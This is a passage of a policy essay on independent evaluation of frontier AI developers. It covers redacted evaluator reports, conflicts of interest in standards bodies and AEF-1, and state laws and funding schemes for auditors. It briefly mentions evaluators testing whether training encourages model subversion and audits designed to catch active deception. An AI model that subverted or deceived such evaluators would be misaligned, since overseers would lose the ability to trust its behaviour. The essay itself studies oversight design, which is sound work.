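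The letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Reuters reports that companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams to stop the teams leaking intellectual property. Staff would be unlikely to speak candidly if an observer sat in on their interviews. An observer who only monitored what evaluators copied from the company's computers would do much less harm, and would probably prevent most of the leaks that companies have reason to fear.

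Another proposal under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals, who can't forget what they have learned about a rival's training methods. Applying the rule to whole organisations would have serious drawbacks, because there are few qualified evaluators and each would become more dependent on the one company that had let it in. Each would also lose the chance to notice that one company's safeguards were much worse than another's.

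### Trade secrets and publishable findings

Companies could use trade secrets as a pretext for removing embarrassing findings, but secrecy and openness would conflict even if they never did. One person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the answer to Apollo's question about whether training encourages subversion depends on exactly what OpenAI rewards its models for, which a rival would very much like to know.

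Secrecy can also serve public safety. McCandlish argues that the details Anthropic redacted could help other developers speed up. Anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should take this argument seriously, although it is also convenient for Anthropic.

Marking redactions is the easiest remedy, but how much it helps depends on what information the marks include. Suppose an evaluator has ten reassuring findings and ten worrying ones. The company removes two of the reassuring findings and six of the worrying ones, all for honest commercial reasons, because it is hard to describe a fault in a training method without describing the method. The reader sees eight reassuring findings and four worrying ones, and concludes that things are going fairly well. If the report discloses only that eight findings were redacted, the reader can't tell whether the missing findings were mostly reassuring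 or mostly worrying. If it also discloses that six of the eight were worrying, the reader can recover the original balance without learning any secrets.

OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Apollo has negotiated a more useful term, which lets it explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers have to trust Apollo's account of what they can't see.

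A neutral arbiter could reduce the trust required. The arbiter would read the disputed passages in confidence, as a judge may do with disputed documents, and decide whether each contains a real trade secret and whether the report's conclusion depends on it. For METR's November assessment, an arbiter might well have agreed with Anthropic that the redacted evidence was too sensitive to publish. But the arbiter could also have stated publicly whether that evidence supported METR's estimate, which would have given readers a second opinion on the part of the report they were least able to check.

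A neutral arbiter for disputes over redactions would be hard to find, because most people who can understand the evidence have ties to an AI company or an evaluator. Both sides would have to agree on the arbiter before any dispute arose, or each would hold out for someone sympathetic. The company would also have to agree in advance to accept the decision, since an arbiter who can only advise could not stop it from redacting. OpenAI's announcement has a section on oversight and dispute resolution, so the company expects disagreements, but a procedure in which OpenAI made the final decision would not provide a neutral arbiter.

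Evaluators could report confidentially to a regulator, whose officials could read the full text without passing it to the company's rivals. Like Gujarat's pollution board, the regulator could also act on the reports if it had similar powers and staff who understood the evidence. But the public would have to trust the regulator instead of the company, and some people would find that no easier.

The signatories of the open letter ask for a weaker version, direct communication with the company's board and other privileged oversight bodies. This needs no new law, and directors can order changes immediately. They can also read trade secrets without exposing them to outsiders. But they are responsible for the company's commercial success as well as its safety, so a report to the board should supplement a public report.

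All of these remedies concern information that the evaluator has already seen. None would have helped the Hugging Face investigators get the full transcripts sooner. To address such delays, an evaluator could publish a log of what it asked for, when it asked, and what the company refused or delivered late. Apollo Research has made a similar commitment to list in each report the questions it couldn't assess. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A log would reveal a lack of access fairly quickly, but learning whether the findings had any influence would take longer and require someone to check what the company did after the evaluators left.

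## Conflicts of interest in standards bodies and professional associations

A standard can affect every assessment in the field, not just the one covered by a contract between an evaluator and a company. Regulators, courts and buyers often use existing standards because they lack the time or knowledge to write their own. The people who write these standards usually either must follow them or sell services to those who must.

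### How dual roles shape a rule

Writing a standard can take years of meetings, and standards bodies rarely pay committee members for their time. A manufacturer whose sales depend on the result can afford to send an engineer, but a customer who would gain a few dollars from a better rule can't justify attending, even if there are millions of such customers.

A committee that excluded everyone with a commercial interest would lose much of its expertise. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier AI systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

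Conflicts of interest can influence a standard without anyone acting in bad faith. Most people think their own way of working is reasonable, so a rule that condemns it will seem too strict to them. Suppose seven evaluators want to limit the share of revenue that an independent evaluator may earn from AI developers. Their own shares are 0%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and each supports any limit it already meets. The strictest limit they could adopt is 10% by majority vote, but 60% if everyone must agree. Standards bodies often work by consensus to protect minorities, but in this example consensus gives a veto to the member with the most to lose.

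Members can also make a rule too strict, if they can meet it and their competitors can't. Two such cases reached the US Supreme Court.

### A boiler code and a competitor's product

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers that nearly every American state has adopted into law. In 1971 the code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, sold one with a time delay and had just won over an important customer.

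John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME's staff followed their usual routine and passed the letter to Hardin as the subcommittee's chairman, and he drafted the reply. In it, he warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a delay. The reply went out on ASME's stationery, and McDonnell & Miller used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

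In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that ASME was liable under antitrust law, although it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The majority reasoned that ASME had lent these men its reputation and was best placed to stop them from abusing it.

James and Hardin needed only to control how the code was interpreted, since its wording had not changed. Most standards bodies watch interpretations less closely than new drafts.

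### A vote on plastic pipe

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises every three years. Many governments adopt the code as law. In 1980 Indian Head proposed that the code allow plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, as an alternative to steel. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a majority vote at the annual meeting.

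Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people, including salesmen's staff and one sales director's wife, and spent more than $100,000 on the effort. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

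The association's board let the vote stand because nobody had broken its rules. Allied Tube argued in court that American antitrust law's protection for lobbying governments covered its conduct, because it had only tried to influence what would become law. The Supreme Court refused, by seven votes to two, to extend that protection to a private association whose members had a financial interest in the result. But the Court recognised that private standards can benefit the public when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures keep members with a financial interest from biasing them.

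Both cases reached the courts because a company with the means to sue had lost money. An overly lenient standard often has no such victim, because everyone who helps set it benefits and the harm falls on the public, which may not notice for years. Antitrust law is therefore poorly suited to correcting the kind of bias that most worries critics of AI standards.

### American accountants before 2002

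American accountants' system of self-regulation proved too lenient. Until 2002 their professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the standards for auditing public companies. Large accounting firms reviewed each other's procedures every three years. A Public Oversight Board supervised these reviews, but the profession paid for the board. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether firms were obeying independence rules, and the institute's section for firms that audited public companies refused to pay for the reviews.

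Deloitte peer-reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality control in 2001. Andersen announced the favourable result at the start of 2002, about a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. Deloitte may well have followed the procedures correctly, because peer reviewers examined a firm's system of quality control and only a sample of its audits. But the few firms able to review Andersen were all subject to the same kind of review, and none had much reason to make it harsher.

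The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave oversight of public company audits to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Only two of its five members may be accountants, and it is funded by fees that public companies must pay by law, so the profession can't stop an inquiry by withholding funds. The board still needed the profession's expertise, and in 2003 it adopted the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' existing auditing standards on an interim basis because it had none of its own. The change didn't eliminate conflicts of interest either. KPMG later hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty.

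### AEF-1

AI evaluators have no equivalent of that board. Their closest thing to a code of independence is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded the forum, which NPR describes as an industry group, and METR also helped with AEF-1, so evaluators were largely writing rules for themselves.

Section 2.2 contains the condition that the "system provider", the company whose system is being evaluated, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This would exclude an evaluator that the company owned or ran, but it is a fairly weak test for conflicts of interest created by payment. A company can provide a useful part of an evaluator's income without controlling it, and the evaluator may still be reluctant to lose the money.

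Evaluators' own rules on payment vary considerably. METR doesn't charge for assessing risks. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of the research nonprofit's total. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal for donations, puts earned revenue at about 20% of its funding but doesn't show how much of that comes from frontier developers. Transluce hopes to turn this revenue into a sustainable business. A ban on all income from developers would have had little effect on METR but might have caused trouble for Transluce, whereas all three could probably satisfy a test of control. One would expect a group of evaluators to choose roughly that kind of rule out of self-interest, but they could also have an innocent reason, since a stricter rule could leave the field to the few organisations with generous donors.

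The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is firmer on payment, because its ban on payments that depend on an evaluator's findings extends to any "other reward". Those words could cover a job offer that depends on a favourable report, although an employer is unlikely to put that condition in writing.

Section 2.4 of AEF-1 sets a broad requirement that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A checklist turns this into specific questions, such as whether any of the staff simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors. Evaluators complete the checklist themselves, so its wording determines much of what readers learn.

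### Bak-Coleman's gaps

In December 2026 Bak-Coleman published a list of five gaps in AEF-1, illustrated with a hypothetical evaluator who has given his sister his shares in an AI company. The evaluator's father funds him through a charity and has invested in the company. During the evaluation his sister offers him a job there, and he fears that if his report is harsh he will lose the job and any later evaluations. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

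The job offer is plainly a potential conflict of interest, so section 2.4 would still require an evaluator to disclose it, even if the checklist doesn't ask about it. But people filling in a long form tend to answer only the questions it asks, and a dishonest evaluator could answer all of them truthfully without mentioning the offer.

The question about employment has the clearest gap, because "simultaneously" leaves out people who have recently left a company, finished consulting for it or received an offer from it. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR correctly answered "No" to the question, even though one of its evaluators had been in job talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks separately, which counts in its favour, but the checklist didn't require it to. Bak-Coleman gives two more examples. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR helped with a METR report that evaluated OpenAI,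 and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. His case comes closer to a self-review threat, because he had contributed to work on the same model.

Disclosure is an easy remedy for conflicts of interest because it takes only a single line. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months of an article's submission. Disqualifying every evaluator with such a tie would probably exclude much of the field.

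Section 2.2 also leaves a gap concerning competitors, because it covers only the system provider. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking the rule. Section 2.4(3) would require an evaluator to disclose any equity stake a competitor holds in it, so Goodfire, which is to work inside OpenAI, would have to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. Two American heart associations go further for their medical guidelines. They let a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. The September letter partly closes the gap by ruling out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though it might still allow a minority investment.

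Bak-Coleman's objection about family, friends and colleagues is partly right. Adding a question about siblings' shares would be easy. Friendships are much harder to define, and in a field this small a full list might run to several pages and be of little use to readers.

AEF-1 can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access, but this is hardly a flaw in its disclosure rules. Nearly every evaluator that needs a company's cooperation has the same fear, so disclosing it wouldn't help readers tell a compromised evaluator from a sound one. A solution would have to bind the companies. The September letter says companies shouldn't retaliate, though it would be hard to prove that a company had declined to renew a contract in retaliation.

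The fifth gap is that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it could ask the largest ones. Many of the forum's members depend on charities linked to AI investors, so they would find questions about these stakes the most awkward to answer, and their critics most want them answered. The members may have thought such stakes too remote to matter, and the effect on any single evaluator is probably small, but disclosure would let readers judge that for themselves.

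Bak-Coleman also observes that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while medical journal editors use a policy of about one page. Nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, around a third are to the members' own work, and he found no engagement with the large literature on conflicts of interest. The committee relied on its members' expertise in testing AI systems, and the limits of that expertise may explain the gaps in AEF-1 better than self-interest does.

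AEF-1's title describes its requirements as "minimum operating conditions", so evaluators are free to do more. METR, for example, asks how a reasonable outsider would see its conflicts. But people who rely on a standard often see only that the evaluator met it.

### Developers' guidance on their own assessors

Frontier developers have written guidance too, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) is useful in places. It recommends, for example, that assessors check whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only a general grasp of microbiology, and whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. Following this advice could expose weaknesses in the members' own tests.

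However, the report leaves developers a lot of discretion. They may engage assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. A developer could decide in good faith that the appropriate time was after its product launch. For repeating a developer's tests, the report calls for assessors to be independent of the development process, which is a weaker requirement than independence from the developer.

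The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said its report on third-party assessments mainly described what its members did or had considered doing, and that prescribed standards didn't yet exist. This is a reasonable way to begin. But the next month, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it recommended that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draw on the practices in the Forum's reports, including that one, for a standard on testing and evaluating AI. If NIST agreed, its standard for developers would be based partly on what the largest developers already did.

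There is nothing improper about this. NIST had invited comments, the developers know more than most people about testing frontier models, and anyone can read what they proposed. The outcome is uncertain, because NIST is only preparing a first draft for international standards bodies to develop. It expects to have no more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor, and doesn't plan to prescribe specific methods. But leaving the methods vague carries its own risk, because someone will have to decide later whether a particular test was good enough. James and Hardin showed how valuable that power can be.

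### Advocates and vendors

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers. It doesn't build AI models, so it has no product of its own to defend. Its founder, Miles Brundage, previously worked on policy at OpenAI. He and many co-authors proposed the four levels of assurance for AI audits.

AVERI's main conflict of interest is an advocacy threat. It exists to make audits universal, so it has a reason to conclude that audits work and would find it awkward to report that they reassure the public without making anyone safer. Its levels of assurance are some evidence against this bias, because they place even METR's well-regarded review of Anthropic at the bottom of the scale. However, a scale that shows how much audits need to improve is also a good argument for funding more work on them.

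When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million. The donors included Coefficient Giving, the nonprofit Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, so it shares AVERI's cause. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance and certification for AI agents, and would gain customers if audits became a standard business requirement. Employees who hold shares in an AI company might lose money from strict auditing rules, or gain if the rules kept out smaller competitors. Several of these donors could benefit from more audits, whatever their quality, though none has an obvious interest in making audits lenient towards OpenAI in particular.

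Vendors also write standards. In May 2026 AIQA Global (2026), which rates how well companies govern their use of AI, published six principles for deciding which raters deserve trust. Its chairman said they weren't the company's "competitive moat". Much of the content is sensible, such as the principle that raters should have no commercial ties to the organisations they assess. Two other principles fit AIQA's own product well: assurance must not rest on "narrative attestation", and providers must produce scores on a consistent scale. METR's reviews of Anthropic are mostly narrative and give no such score, so they would probably fail. Scores are easier to compare, but no one can sensibly reduce Anthropic's argument about sabotage to a number.

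### The European committee

European standards on AI have more legal weight. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and a joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the detailed technical standards. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements. A company can comply in other ways, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements.

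In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 78 of the committee's 143 members (55%) came from companies or consultancies, while 9% came from civil society groups. Consultancies can later sell advice on the standard they helped to write, so a complicated standard would benefit them, even if the manufacturers on the committee would prefer a simple one.

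The count shows who drafts the standards, but it overstates how much companies control the result. The formal votes on a European standard belong to the national standards bodies, which are supposed to reflect a range of views in each country. Some consumer, environmental and trade-union groups receive EU money to take part, and the Commission can refuse to give a weak standard legal effect. These are real checks, but they all apply only after the experts have settled most of the text. A national official reading a 100-page draft can more easily object to a bad clause than notice that a good one is missing. Counting members also can't show whether companies weakened any particular standard. That would require tracing clauses through successive drafts.

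### Safeguards

The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies in the United States, expects no single interest group to hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard, or a majority of the votes on any other standard. If companies and consultancies counted as one group, the European committee's membership would exceed the limit for safety standards. AI Evaluator Forum would exceed it by much more, since nearly all its members are evaluators.

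Whether a committee is balanced depends on how its members are grouped. An evaluator, a campaigning nonprofit and a university centre could fill three categories yet share a main donor. Bak-Coleman notes that Page Hedley of Guidelight has worked at a university centre, OpenAI and a charity, so one person could have represented several categories in turn. Standards bodies that want balance in AI would have to ask about funding and recent employment as well as current employers. The makers of plastic conduit also discovered that balance on a committee achieves little if someone else has the final vote.

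Many standards bodies publish drafts, invite comments from anyone and reply to objections. This helps outsiders who can't attend meetings and makes it harder to slip in a self-serving clause. But commenting well takes time and knowledge, so the best-funded participants are likely to write many of the comments. Public comment also wouldn't have helped Hydrolevel, because the subcommittee's chairman answered the inquiry without publishing a draft. A rule against answering questions in which one's employer has an interest would have helped much more.

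Under International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rules, bodies that certify management systems, the procedures by which an organisation controls its own work, may not also sell consultancy on those systems. Staff who have advised a client normally have to wait at least two years before they can help audit it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies these rules to bodies that certify AI management systems and also sets out what their auditors must know about AI.

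The ISO rule deals directly with the self-review threat. AI evaluators don't have to follow it, but it gives a sense of how far their practices are from those of established certifiers. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its continued support for companies developing safety policies, and METR also reviews those companies. If METR had advised one of them on its own policy, a similar rule would make the staff involved wait two years before assessing that company. General advice published for everyone would probably be acceptable.

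Under ISO/IEC 42006, the company still chooses and pays the certifier, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the standard's impartiality rules, like most existing ones, cover who controls the auditor but not shared technology or altered evidence. A certificate for a management system shows that a company has suitable procedures for handling risk, not that its models are safe.

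### The case for expert self-regulation

Self-regulation has sometimes worked well. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, without waiting for a law. It became the first TÜV, one of a family of inspection bodies that now test products ranging from cars to medical devices.

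Experts can also write rules quickly and revise them when the technology changes, which matters in AI because a test can become too easy within months. People in the trade know which shortcuts are tempting, and they are more likely to follow rules they helped write. A regulator with no experience of AI might demand documents that are easy to check but do little for safety. The boiler and electrical codes probably prevented many deaths, despite what happened in 1971 and 1980. AEF-1 has flaws, but evaluators had no common checklist before it.

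Governments have begun to write their own guidance. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Public bodies from nine countries and the EU also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. The network produced its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* in July 2026. Public bodies don't sell evaluations, which removes one conflict, but they aren't entirely disinterested. The network wants to encourage the adoption of advanced AI as well as measure it. The UK's institute tests models itself and has supported METR, so it is helping to write guidance for a field it both works in and funds.

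The German boiler owners insured each other, so a careless inspection could cost every member money. This gave them a further reason to be strict, which AI developers largely lack. An insurer's involvement isn't a guarantee, since Hardin worked for one. But under mutual insurance, the people who wrote the rules shared the losses when the rules failed, whereas most victims of a serious AI disaster would probably have no connection with the companies or evaluators that had set the standard.

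## Other ways to appoint, pay and license auditors

Even a strict standard achieves little if a company can pick a lenient auditor to apply it. Several proposals and a few recent laws are therefore meant to change the relationship between auditors and the companies they audit. These measures differ mainly in who appoints the auditor, who pays it, who can dismiss it, and who bears the consequences if its verdict is wrong.

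### Safeguards when the company pays

The least disruptive approach lets the company keep hiring its own auditor but restricts their other dealings. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and a strict separation between auditing and other services such as consulting. Separating the services would reduce the self-review threat, while cooling-off periods address familiarity and auditors' hopes of a job at the company.

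Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending heavily on any one client. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. An auditor whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. It would have to double its income through other work to bring each share down to 10%. The limit for AI may need to be higher. A large consulting firm could easily meet the usual limit, so a strict rule might push work away from the small specialists who know most about AI safety.

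Share ownership is another difficulty, because many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. The paper proposes that a lead auditor hold no shares directly in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Someone who has recently left the company could still answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor. A lead auditor could evade this rule by putting their name to work that the subcontractor had really done. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings might discourage this, and there is evidence that signatures have improved financial audits.

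How much independence Brundage and colleagues ask for depends on the level of assurance. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | What the audit involves | Possible cost | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of tests on one system, with some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts |
| 2 | Months of work, including repeating some of the company's own tests | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods and a spread of clients |
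| 3 | Several years of access to all models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Payment from someone other than the company |
| 4 | Continuous checks designed to catch active deception | Several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

They accept payment by the company only at the two lower levels, where audits are unlikely to detect deliberate fraud anyway. If the company paid for audits at the upper levels, the auditor would also depend more on that one client. Under a 10% limit on the share of income from any one client, an auditor with a contract worth $3 million a year would need an annual income of $30 million, more than twice what METR received in contributions in 2024.

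None of these safeguards stops a company from replacing an auditor it finds too strict. An auditor that wrongly approves a model may damage its own reputation, but the public bears most of the harm. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. They don't choose one, because there is little evidence about which would work.

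### What Illinois, the EU and the White House ask for

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already had frontier AI laws, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that these only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

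The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to be audited every year from 2028. The developer chooses and may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have relevant expertise, list its staff and any conflicts of interest they have, and sign its report.

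This rules out only some conflicts of interest. The audit provisions don't require a cooling-off period, limit how much an auditor may earn from one developer, or ban the auditor from selling that developer other services. The act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term would cover a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic. The ban applies only to the auditor and the developer under audit, so a rival developer could apparently own shares in the auditor.

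The auditor gets a legal right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, so a developer can no longer punish auditors by refusing to admit any. But it can still appoint a different auditor next year, so an auditor who wants to be reappointed has almost as much reason to be agreeable as before.

The scope of the audit may matter more than these gaps. Illinois requires each developer to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied. But the developer sets the framework's thresholds for danger, so even a fully independent auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a framework that was far too lax.

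Developers must publish the report, but may redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if they describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Illinois therefore hasn't created a regulator that could read the full report in confidence and tell the public whether the redactions were fair.

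The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. That condition is understandable because the field has only a few hundred full-time staff, but it gives companies a reason not to search hard. When their paper appeared in January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and Chinese companies had not.

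The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding. It leaves the details of independent evaluation open, so a developer could cite it while choosing, paying and dismissing its own evaluators.

### A common fund

To stop developers from choosing the assessors they pay for, Koivula and Tlaie propose a shared AI Assessment Fund. Developers would contribute to the fund, which would select and pay each assessor. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to meet criteria such as a record of finding flaws in AI systems, and would move to another company after a set period.

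Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025, leading companies were investing between $19 billion and $100 billion, which would make each contribution roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the smallest contribution would cover at least 16 audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest level, so finding enough assessors would probably be harder than finding the money. METR had between 21 and 50 staff in early 2026, and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20.

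The fund would remove the most direct form of the self-interest threat, since a company couldn't reward a lenient assessor with more work. It resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but the auditors there also knew that someone might repeat their measurements. An assessor paid by the fund would lose little by being careless unless the fund checked the assessor's work, and the fund would lose nothing if a dangerous model passed. Rotating assessors might help, because a new assessor has no reason to hide what the previous one missed.

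Companies could still pressure the fund collectively. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded, provide the initial funding. If contributions stayed voluntary, the companies could threaten to stop paying when they disliked the fund's choices. Brundage and colleagues mention a compulsory levy and a pool run by a regulator as alternatives, and either would weaken this threat.

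A fund also can't make a company show an assessor its internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can. This would work better with a fund than with a single evaluator, because the company couldn't respond by finding a more accommodating evaluator.

A large fund would make assessors dependent on its managers instead of on OpenAI or Anthropic. The managers would also approve the methods of evaluation. If they came from one school of thought about AI risk, an assessor who doubted its assumptions might get no work, and the assessors who did get work might all miss the same faults.

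### Verifiers licensed by the state

Under another set of proposals, a government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to certify developers that meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it regulatory markets, and to Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI too poorly to write good rules, and that private verifiers competing for business would keep their standards up to date.

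The developer would typically choose and pay the verifier, so a verifier could lose business by being strict. The government could withdraw a verifier's licence for being too lenient, but, as in Gujarat, the threat would have little effect unless someone checked the verifier's work. Competition among verifiers might make the problem worse, as it may have done among credit rating agencies.

Two drafts of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified AI legal protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. Under another draft, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Either rule would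 have left people harmed by wrongly certified AI to bear much of the loss. It would also have made certificates more valuable to developers, giving them more reason to seek out a lenient verifier.

The legislature dropped this protection before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. By 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the party it assesses. An organisation may still take payment from that party at market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. It must also report each year any funding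 changes that affect its independence.

The law doesn't require the agency to repeat any audits, or require anyone to hire a designated organisation. It directs the agency to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so some of the people affected by the criteria will help develop them.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers individual auditors' conduct in more detail. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who conducts a covered AI audit from 2029 must be on a state register, and the public can report misconduct. While working on an audit, a registered auditor may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company. METR disclosed roughly this situation in its assessment of Anthropic, although that may not have been a covered audit, which SB 813 defines as an audit of controls needed to comply with state law. Earlier drafts of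 AB 1405 also banned auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final version omits both periods and instead includes a general ban on audits where some interest or relationship would be expected to impair the auditor's independence. An auditor could apparently apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

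Illinois requires audits but has no system for licensing auditors, while California has created such a system without requiring audits. A developer operating in both states could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, but neither state would require it to.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. It followed a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act and was still a proposal when AI Frontiers described it. If it or a similar bill passed, Illinois could accept compliance with the federal law in place of its own requirements, as long as the federal audit requirements were at least substantially equivalent. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot in which up to five verifiers may issue certificates that help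 developers in court but don't fully protect them. Virginia has directed a commission to study the idea.

Brundage and colleagues propose adding a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. It would be a nonprofit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. This body would do the checking that a licence needs, but its inspectors would have to come from the same small pool of experts.

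### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Because the insurer has to pay when a model causes harm, it wants to know how dangerous the model is before it sets a price. It can hire its own auditors, charge a careless developer more, or refuse coverage. The developer pays for the audit through its premium, but only the insurer can reward or dismiss the auditor. If the auditor is too lenient, the insurer charges too little and later loses its own capital.

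Having insurers hire the auditors reverses the usual self-interest threat, because insurers gain from accurate audits. Brundage and colleagues, who don't endorse any particular payment model, call insurers "natural principals for auditing services". Insurers would also get some of the feedback that other AI auditors lack. From fairly regular claims for leaked data or faulty code, they would learn which developers were careless, though they might learn little about rarer and more serious failures.

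The incentive to be accurate stops where the insurer's liability does. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion, and a model creates two risks (the numbers are made up):

| Yearly risk | Expected total loss | Insurer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a $500 million loss | $5 million | $5 million |
| 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss | $100 million | $1 million |

The second risk is 20 times as costly to society, but the insurer has five times as much reason to investigate the first. Illinois treats property damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic, so the insurer in this example would stop paying at the threshold for a catastrophe. A higher limit would help, but an insurer can't pay out more than it has, even if the law requires it to. If the government promised to cover the rest, taxpayers would bear that loss and insurers would still have little reason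 to study the risk.

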